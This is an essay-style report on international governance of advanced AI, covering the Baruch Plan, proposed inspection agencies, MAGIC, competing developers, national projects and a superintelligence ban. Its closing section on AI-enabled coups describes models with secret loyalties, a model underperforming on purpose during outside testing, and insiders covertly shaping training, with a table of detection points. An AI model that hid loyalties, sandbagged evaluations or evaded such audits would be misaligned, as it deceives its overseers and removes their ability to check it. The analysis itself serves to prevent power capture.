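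Limits on AI training face a similar difficulty. A threshold that separates harmless from dangerous training today may not do so once developers learn to get more from the same computing power.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN commission. EBSCO describes Baruch's changes to the consultants' plan as slight. The changes kept most of its technical design but added the points the two sides would fight over.

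Baruch wanted guaranteed punishment for any country that broke the agreement, whereas the consultants had said nothing about sanctions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its decisions, and he insisted that none of them be able to use the veto to protect itself or an ally from punishment for atomic violations. He also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once a system of control was working. Other countries would have to open their territory to surveys and give up their own atomic programmes while the Americans still had their weapons.

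He presented this on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing weapons within three months. They would punish violators under their own laws, a committee would work out methods of international control, and the veto would stay. At the time only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have had to destroy them relying only on other countries' promises not to build any.

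On 1 July 1946, during these negotiations, the American navy tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none for Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals still needed Soviet consent, because they next went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government later offered to accept some regular inspection of declared plants but still rejected international ownership. In 1948 the commission reported that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

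### Why it failed

Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Acheson later blamed Baruch for demanding automatic punishment. He thought the demand was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse and would have added little protection, since punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rules. On this view, the original plan had at least some chance.

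David Holloway, who has studied the Soviet bomb programme, is much more doubtful. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and his spies had already supplied much of the American design. Stalin saw the bomb as necessary to the Soviet Union's standing as a great power. International ownership would also have let foreigners run mines and factories inside a closed dictatorship, and the consultants' version required this as much as Baruch's did.

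Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko put more of the responsibility on Washington. They argue that the discovery of Soviet atomic espionage, which became public in early 1946, ended any real American interest in sharing control, and that the Truman administration then proposed terms it expected Moscow to reject. Barton Bernstein, in an older account, blames both sides because neither would take the risks the other demanded.

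Stalin's 1945 order is strong evidence that he wanted a bomb, but weaker evidence that he would have refused every possible agreement, because a government can build a weapon and bargain over it at the same time. All these accounts are compatible with a timing problem, in which the United States would not give up its weapons until controls were working and the Soviet Union would not accept controls while its rival stayed armed. An AI agreement could run into the same problem if the United States insisted on inspecting Chinese data centres before it eased its chip export controls, and China wanted the chips before it allowed inspections.

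States eventually adopted the kind of system that the consultants had rejected. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required most countries to accept its inspections. Governments own their reactors, and the agency checks that no material goes missing. People who now propose "an IAEA for AI" are borrowing from this later system, which requires much less of governments than the 1946 plan would have.

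### A single administration for nanotechnology

The idea of one world authority returned in 2003, this time for molecular manufacturing, a still hypothetical technology that would build products molecule by molecule. Its advocates imagined a "nanofactory", a machine perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that could turn cheap chemicals into almost anything, including weapons and more nanofactories. If the wrong people got one unrestricted machine, they could therefore use it to make thousands more.

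Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, concluded that a single worldwide development programme would be safest. The programme would then distribute its nanofactories widely, with built-in locks that let each machine make only products an administrator had approved. People everywhere would benefit, and most would have little reason to build an unrestricted machine.

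The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) asked for a new international structure to oversee the technology, because the center's founders believed that no existing body could manage it. They wanted the new structure to handle security while protecting commercial interests and the freedom to invent things and give them away. Treder estimated that creating it might take twenty years and warned that the technology could arrive sooner.

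One aim Treder gave in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (2006) was to prevent a monopoly by "one nation, one bloc of nations, or one multinational corporation". A coalition of democracies that alone controlled AGI would be such a monopoly, however well its members governed themselves. But Phoenix and Treder's own solution was also a monopoly, held by an administration that would decide what every factory in the world could produce. They relied on its international character to make this acceptable. Anyone who gained control of the approval system could disarm the world by withholding approvals, or arm one side by granting them.

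Nobody has tested the scheme, because molecular manufacturing has not arrived. But AI companies already use a weaker version of the restricted factory. They keep their models' weights on their own computers, let customers send requests to the models, and try to block dangerous ones. Like the nanofactory's locks, these controls work only while nobody else offers an equally capable, unrestricted alternative.

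### An inspection agency for AI

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported less than a year later that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raises too many different problems for one body, involves too many companies and governments, and divides the great powers.

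Interest returned in 2026, after AI systems broke into real organisations' computers. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) in September. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They want companies to test their most advanced models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to consider founding a body that would write common safety rules, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together once an AI system reached an agreed level of capability.

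The signatories did not specify that level or ask for a pause in development. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of its UN connection. At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres asked governments to set up a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

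In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026), Gabriel Accascina makes the most concrete proposal for what such an agency would do. He wants the UN to work inside AI laboratories, as the IAEA works inside nuclear facilities. He complains that the UN deals with AI only after companies have built it, by discussing ethics and development, and has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States already test leading models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance.

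Accascina describes a recent case in which the American government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the government allowed about a hundred institutions, all American, to use it again. Other countries could neither influence the decision nor check the reasons for it. An international inspector would at least have given them independent information, though the American government would still have made the decision.

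The comparison with the IAEA has a serious weakness. The agency's compulsory inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, Russia and China, accept inspection only of facilities they choose to offer. If an AI agency worked the same way, it would inspect countries without advanced AI thoroughly, while the United States and China decided what to show it. To avoid this, it would have to start with the strongest countries, which the nuclear system never managed to do.

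Uranium is also easier to track than software. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers an AI equivalent of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). This is a strong objection to tracking finished models, which anyone can copy, but a weaker one to inspecting the large data centres where developers train them.

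*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes the second approach. It proposes an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used in a training run and ban research towards superintelligence. Because the parties distrust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and verify how owners use them. A fixed limit on computation follows part of the reasoning of 1946, since an oversized training run would be a violation whatever its purpose. MacAskill's draft treaty would allow some large runs, which would bring back the difficult judgements that the consultants wanted to avoid. But the 2025 paper concedes that advances in AI development would make its limits less effective.

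### What American and Chinese experts could agree on

Specialists from the two leading AI powers have suggested something much more modest. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published recommendations in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

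Sisson and Jiang both worry about a misunderstanding between armed rivals. An AI system might malfunction, or be tampered with, and attack the computer networks that control nuclear weapons. The government under attack could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protections for energy, finance and health care. He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different practices.

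Jiang also proposes a military hotline, through which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental or still under investigation. But experience with such lines is discouraging. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

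None of this requires an inspection agency or a jointly owned laboratory. The two governments have since agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure includes verification or enforcement. The talks and the channel could make an accidental war less likely, but they would do nothing to stop either government from using AI to dominate other countries or its own citizens.

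The dialogue is still useful evidence about what rivals can discuss. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) attributes the dialogue's survival through years of tension to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Both sides want to avoid an accidental nuclear war. A universal agency with real authority over training would need both to want limits on how powerful their best AI systems become, and it is less clear that they do.

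### One developer for the whole world

The modern proposal most similar to the Atomic Development Authority is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such development elsewhere, fund the consortium jointly and share the benefits fairly. It would put safety ahead of speed and keep its work highly secure. Companies could still build narrower systems, such as one for a particular medical task.

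MAGIC would make violations easy to define, much as international ownership of uranium would have done. If only one organisation may train the most advanced models, any other that trains one is breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. MAGIC would also have no commercial rival to race against. Hausenloy and his colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to such a ban and how they would enforce it.

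MacAskill's project would have a similar monopoly, but with an American majority. A universal version of MAGIC would need a division of power that the United States and China could both accept. Each would presumably demand a way to block decisions that threatened it. The consultants of 1946 hoped to reduce the danger of a seizure by spreading plants around the world. A single secure developer would give up some of that protection.

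### Would dictatorships gain a veto?

Supporters of a coalition fear that a universal body would give authoritarian governments power over the most important technology in the world. Those governments might block decisions, send spies as staff or demand a share of the technology as a condition of joining. These fears are reasonable, but how serious they are depends on what the body does.

If the United States and China both joined an inspection agency, a Chinese inspector in an American data centre might learn how many chips it contains and how large a training run its operators have carried out. If China later left the agency, it would keep that knowledge but would not have the model. In a joint laboratory, Chinese staff would help to train the model and might learn the methods behind it, so China could build its own version much faster after leaving. The same is true in the other direction,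 so each government can accept inspection while trusting the other much less than a joint laboratory would require.

An inspection agency also doesn't have to give any state a veto over its findings. The IAEA's board has 35 member states, which decide by majority vote. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and Russia and China voted with the majority. Permanent members can use their veto at the next stage, when the Security Council decides what to do. An AI agency could publish its findings even if a permanent member then blocked sanctions, and other governments could respond on their own.

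Democracies can obstruct inspection too. Ryan acknowledges that in 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. The episode also shows that excluding dictatorships would not guarantee agreement.

But inspection requires less trust partly because it achieves less. The inspected country keeps its laboratories and can expel the inspectors, which is why the consultants of 1946 wanted international ownership. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later. But a government that expelled inspectors after training a dangerous AI model could use it the same day, because it would not need to produce any more material. Inspectors would therefore need the power to stop a training run before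 it finished, which would require considerably more trust than the right to inspect.

An authoritarian government could also influence what the agency counts as unsafe. The World Internet Conference's report gives China's rules on generative AI as an example of how to reduce the risks of AI-generated content. The Carnegie Endowment notes that those rules also restrict content related to the "subversion of state power". A universal body with a broad duty to promote safe AI might legitimize censorship. A mandate limited to biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control would reduce this risk, and governments of every kind have reason to fear those dangers.

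Such a narrow mandate would fit the Carnegie Endowment's alternative to a single institution, which is a set of overlapping bodies with different members. Scientific assessment and safety standards could be open to every state, while a smaller group shared sensitive technology. But a government unhappy with one body could move to another or found its own. A narrow universal agency would also offer no protection to people whose own government uses AI to watch and silence them, and a dictatorship would be unlikely to join an agency that protected them.

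## The case against a joint project: competing developers, one national project, or a ban

A joint project would merge rival developers into one organisation, or at least put them under one authority. Some people who fear AI-assisted dictatorship as much as MacAskill and Bengio think this would be dangerous, and would rather keep several developers and regulate them. Others would sooner trust one elected government with the technology than a committee of governments. Still others want nobody to build superintelligence until scientists know how to control it.

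### Several developers under common rules

Forethought published the opposite view a year before MacAskill's plan. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging the West's AGI developers would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power.

Few people outside an AI company can tell whether it is lying about its systems, and many of those people work for its competitors. If one project employed them all, hardly anyone would have both the skill and the motive to expose it. Competitors also have to sell their best systems or lose customers, which gives everybody else access to AI almost as capable as the developers' own, whereas a sole developer could keep its best systems to itself. One project would also probably become more entangled with the White House than any of five competing developers would, because a president has time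 to work closely with only a few companies. The project and the White House would then be less able to restrain each other.

A single project could promise to sell access and admit auditors, but its leaders could later abandon those promises, whereas a company that stops selling to the public loses money to its rivals. Forethought's researchers had seen no plan that would stop a centralised project from ignoring its own checks once it had enormous power. MacAskill's shutdown switches and split keys are meant to prevent this. His nine founders would also tie the project less closely to a single president, though they would not restore the rival experts or the pressure to sell.

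The effect on theft is harder to judge. One project has fewer security systems that can fail and more money to spend on each. But it is also a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and start earlier, and a large enough project could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the companies it replaced. Forethought expects a merger to keep out weaker thieves more reliably than it would keep out China, which has the most skill and the strongest reason to persist.

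Part of MacAskill's argument is that governments will take control of AGI anyway. The 2024 analysis disputes this. Training costs may reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both make a profit. A government can also get the military technology it wants through contracts, as it does with aircraft manufacturers. To keep the leading developer from pulling too far ahead, regulators could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods).

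Forethought's researchers say they could easily be wrong. Their conclusion would change if only a single project could be made secure, if regulation failed to slow the race between companies, or if AI were more likely to escape human control than they think. They put the chance of such an escape below 10 per cent. They also believe that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. One of their compromises would limit a central project to the basic training and safety testing of models, which competing companies would then adapt and sell.

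### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI proposed its own set of common rules on 30 November 2026, in a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They would limit how far superintelligence outstrips people, and loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

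The thresholds would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. In general, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that came next.

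Perplexity is easy to calculate, but companies could compare their scores only if they used the same test text and adjusted for the different ways their models divide it up. A developer can also make a model more capable by giving it tools or more time to reason, without changing its perplexity. OpenAI accepts that regulators would need other tests as well.

Altman and Brockman support their case with their own experience. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories were working to similar standards, and they say the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Their experience is a good argument for shared rules, but it also supports MacAskill's claim that rivals find it hard to slow down together.

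The statement gives no figures for its limits and does not name anyone to enforce them. The accord six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details would matter greatly, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also has a commercial interest in common standards because they would restrain its competitors, while a joint project or a ban would threaten its business.

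### Owning shares in the developers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Each company would obey the laws of its home country, whose government would promise not to confiscate it. In his example, one foreign country might own up to 20 per cent of a company. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept common AI rules, though some of the 1,000-vote shares might go to founders.

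Bostrom expects shareholders to defend the companies against seizure. If the US government tried to confiscate one, influential people in America and abroad would lose money, so they would have a personal reason to object. Rival governments that owned shares would gain from the company's success, so they might be a little less eager to race or sabotage it. The company and its home government would each keep enough power to restrain the other. Property law is also older and better tested than any new treaty organisation, and Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep its secrets.

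Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *f* of the population owns something equally and nobody else owns any, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. Americans make up about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

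But this argument applies more to money than to control. A share with 1,000 votes outweighs many ordinary ones, and Bostrom himself notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. A Kenyan teacher whose pension fund owned shares would get some of the profits but almost no say in what the AI did. People too poor to save would get neither, unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

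Bostrom, like MacAskill, would make confiscation even harder by spreading data centres across several countries and letting foreign governments shut down the American ones. In his version, each government would regularly send a signed message, and the computers would stop if too few arrived. If nine governments held keys and the computers needed four messages, at least six governments would have to stay silent to stop them.

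The company and the government would restrain each other least when AI was improving fastest. Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation would then be too slow, and that officials and executives might have to work together very closely. The outcome would depend heavily on who those people were. If they got on well, the company and the government might stop restraining each other.

Shareholders may also oppose a pause. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly promised to spend at least 518 billion dollars on computing over the next decade, and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time, for a total that Aaron Day (2026) puts at 81.3 billion dollars in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*. Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo" in a preface to the paper, and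 does not claim great confidence in it. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, but he agrees with MacAskill that close rivals make it harder to pause.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Day, an advocate of open-weight models, would spread control more widely than Bostrom would. He argues that companies such as Anthropic want to charge rent for their models and that Washington wants to be able to shut them off, and that neither can do so when a model runs on a person's own computer. The American order that took Anthropic's best models offline in June supports his point about Washington, and anyone who had downloaded a model could have kept using it.

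Local governments and research networks in Kenya, Nigeria and India already use open weights to build tools for health care and farming, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, a United Nations agency. The ITU also reports the criticism that users of "open" models often still depend on other people's data and cloud computers.

Open weights protect people from being cut off from a model and give them some ability to defend themselves, but they don't make people equal to whoever owns the largest data centres. Even if a million people have the same file, a government with a million chips can run far more copies of it than any of them can. There is also no reason to steal open weights, since anyone can download them. But nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to help criminals make a biological weapon.

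### What rivalry costs

More developers mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that nobody else can contain, the total risk is 2 per cent with one developer, almost 10 per cent with five (1 − 0.98⁵), and about 33 per cent with twenty. Racing would make this worse by raising each developer's risk.

The calculation somewhat overstates the case for a merger, because a single project might also build several dangerous systems, each with its own chance of failing. Competitors can also make one another safer by examining each other's products and publishing safety research. Forethought thinks customers may reward safety if they can tell which systems are safe.

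Much therefore depends on whether the other developers could contain a disaster. If one company's chief executive used its AI to attempt a coup, four companies with comparable systems might help the government to stop him, but they would be much less help if someone released an engineered virus. Competition protects best against capture by a small group and worst against theft, because thieves need to find only one careless developer. Having several companies also offers less protection against a government than it appears to, because most of the leading ones are subject to American law.

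### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to take charge of AGI within a few years, perhaps with private companies as contractors. He thought no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and no private chief executive should command a technology so decisive in war. A government, he argued, would have a chain of command and answer to Congress, the courts and the voters. He also argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work before China caught up. His plan partly overlaps with Belfield's, since he wanted to involve close allies.

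Some defenders of national ownership in 2026 care less about beating China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. After some readers took this as a call for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted to expropriate the companies. Ackerman also objects that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state. But nationalisation would bring the security agencies closer to the technology unless Congress also restricted what those agencies could do.

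President Trump has raised a much smaller step, saying that the American government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The model would be the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, which did not include a board seat. A stake like that would bring in money but not create a single project or a chain of command. Adam Thierer opposes government ownership altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that people have called for central management of every major new technology.

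Forethought's analysis casts doubt on the claim that one project would be faster. Pooling America's chips would speed up training, but bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could cancel the gain. China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the American supply. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause development when a pause was most useful.

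Tighter secrecy is the more plausible advantage, since intelligence agencies know how to vet staff and isolate computers. But Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, reported in Persuasion in June 2026 that the head of the National Security Agency had confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A national project would have to defend itself against attackers with similar AI.

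Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, objects to secrecy itself. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he worries that a developer might automate AI research before the public knows the system exists. A few executives and officials would then decide the AI's aims, and only a few safety researchers could check whether it had adopted them. Those executives and officials could also use the AI to outmanoeuvre anyone who might hold them to account. Congress and the courts can't restrain a programme they don't know about, so secrecy undermines Aschenbrenner's main reason for trusting the government.

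Kokotajlo wants developers to tell the public what their best internal systems can do, what goals they have given them and why they consider them safe. A national project could publish all this and still guard the weights. But publishing would give up the advantage of surprise and show Chinese planners how far behind they were. Governments that see AGI mainly as a weapon would be reluctant to accept that, and a secretive coalition would face the same pressure not to publish.

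Of the four ways of losing control, a national project is best at preventing theft and worst at preventing a government from using the technology undemocratically, because that government would already have it. A president with authoritarian ambitions would gain control of it on taking office. People in other countries would depend on the goodwill of voters and judges in a state where they have no rights.

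### A ban on superintelligence

In 2023 Miotti helped propose MAGIC, the single global developer. By 2026 he was arguing for an international ban, because he sees no technical method in sight for controlling AI far more capable than people. If he is right, careful voting rules would not help, since even the most democratic institution would lose control of what it built. A ban also appeals to people who expect superintelligence to obey its owners but think no owner could be trusted with so much power.

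In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Supporters of a ban include Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

Some campaigners ask for less than a treaty. In his *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable if their systems cause serious harm, and halt the development of self-improving AI. Each country could do this without waiting for the others, and could bar companies that refused to comply from its market. But a large country that declined could continue developing self-improving AI.

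*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains the most detailed proposed treaty. The researchers argue that a ban has to cover everyone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another developer might catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

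Their draft sets limits on the number of calculations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No restriction |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The prohibition applies from one-thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. It would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ calculations respectively. People could keep using existing models.

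To keep anyone from breaking these limits in secret, the treaty would also require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so they would need about two years at full speed, or four at half speed, to reach the prohibited level. They could reach 10²² calculations in roughly a week, so small experiments would remain possible.

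Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, informants and inspections. Miotti thinks this is feasible because the industry is concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Large data centres are also visible from space, and the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

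Software is harder to control. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could in five years achieve what now takes 243 times as much computation. To prevent this, the treaty would prohibit research into better methods for training general AI, but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The MIRI researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited work.

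### Who would enforce the ban?

An authority that could find the world's AI chips, monitor their use and question scientists about their research would be powerful even if it never built a model. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Countries that refused to join could not lawfully own or operate the restricted chips. They would face export controls and sanctions, and if these failed, members could take stronger measures to disrupt their work. Anyone who broke the training limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

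Such powers would be easy to abuse. Either government could treat a domestic opponent's research as a violation. The two could also agree to overlook each other's projects while suppressing everyone else's. Most of the world would have no vote on the council, and one of the two governments with a vote is a dictatorship. A ban also would not stop governments from using existing AI for surveillance.

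The MIRI researchers acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. An abusive inspectorate could do great harm, but other governments could still resist it, and it would have no superintelligence to use against them. If superintelligence is far away or impossible, the world would accept the surveillance for much less benefit.

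A ban is the best protection against capture by insiders, since they would have no superintelligence to capture. It is weakest against outsiders, or members who cheat, building superintelligence on their own. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI, and the MIRI team concedes that a country might therefore break out of the agreement before others could respond.

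The MIRI researchers expect the ban might have to last for decades, but they do not intend it to be permanent. They list the creation of an AI development project under global monitoring as one possible condition for lifting it. The world would then need to decide who should run that project, though it would have had more time to work out how to keep it safe.

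## Could a small group inside take control?

Governments can vote on how to use a joint project's model, but their votes have little effect if the director and a few engineers have secretly decided whose instructions it will follow.

### Why coups needed many people

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so in a crisis most want to be on the winning side. The plotters have to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. To make this believable, they capture a radio station, announce that senior generals support them, and occupy important buildings. Sometimes they call the top commanders together, tell them everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

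A tenth of an army can win this way, even if the rest would prefer the old government, because nobody can safely find out what the others think. But the plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need the rest of the country to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it gave way to a more democratic one.

Elected leaders who remove the limits on their own power, as happened in Venezuela, also need officials to carry out their orders and supporters to accept a justification for each step.

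Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts were rare in established democracies because soldiers were loyal to democratic institutions and expected other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could remove this protection if it could do the work of soldiers and officials. Davidson and his colleagues mean systems far more capable than those of 2025. Such systems would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and could also control robots.

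### Three ways AI could replace the helpers

**AI workers could be loyal only to those in charge.** This could happen openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. In another, an army trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if they conflict.

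The director of a joint project would not command an army. But as AI took over the research, the director would need fewer human researchers, leaving fewer people who might refuse an order or warn a member government. Forethought therefore wants employees to keep some influence over AI development even after AI could replace them.

**AI could have secret loyalties.** An AI system with a secret loyalty would seem to serve its users while advancing somebody else's interests. If it helped to build the next model, it could pass the loyalty on, and that model could do the same. Eventually, a government might put a model with the same loyalty in charge of weapons.

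A joint project could be more dangerous than a national one in this respect. If nine governments used the same model in their ministries and armed forces, a hidden loyalty in that model would affect all nine. A compromised national model would at first threaten only the government that used it.

**A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems.** Developers already use their models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research sped up greatly, an internal model a few months ahead of the public one might be much more capable. The people with access could ask it how to outmanoeuvre their opponents, or have it find weaknesses in military computers.

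Member governments might have a legal right to use the joint project's best model, but only the technical staff would know for certain which model that was. A model secretly loyal to the director could also do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it, so that they underestimated its capabilities.

### What several governments would add

A president who appointed the head of a national project could protect or lead a conspiracy. In a joint project, the other governments could object, send their own auditors and refuse to use a model they found suspicious. Plotters would also have to overcome several countries' armed forces. Forethought recommends that allied nations, legislatures and courts all oversee any centralised project.

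But all these overseers would be examining the same set of weights, made by one technical team. If nine inspectors read the same report from the director's office, they have only one source of evidence. Each might also assume that another country had checked the details.

Few outsiders could expose a single project, which would matter especially for secret loyalties. Davidson and his co-authors expect such a project to know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect these loyalties, and the AI systems it used for auditing might themselves be compromised.

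In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a carefully designed central project could still be an improvement, because so little currently restrains AI companies or a president who wants to use their systems. He expects several regulated projects to be safer than one. Additional governments would therefore help much more if they contributed their own experts and computers than if they only had votes.

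### A director and three engineers

Suppose a joint project is about to train its next model. The director and three engineers control the final stage of training, which shapes the model's behaviour and goals. They want the model to secretly favour the director. The table shows who would have a chance to catch them.

| Stage | Who could notice | What they might see |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Security staff and whoever keeps track of compute | Requests for unmonitored access, or large computing jobs that nobody can explain |
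| During training | Code reviewers and people who check the training data | Unreviewed changes, an extra training stage, or examples that favour one person |
| Testing | Auditors outside the training team | An occasional revealing answer, or unusual patterns inside the model |
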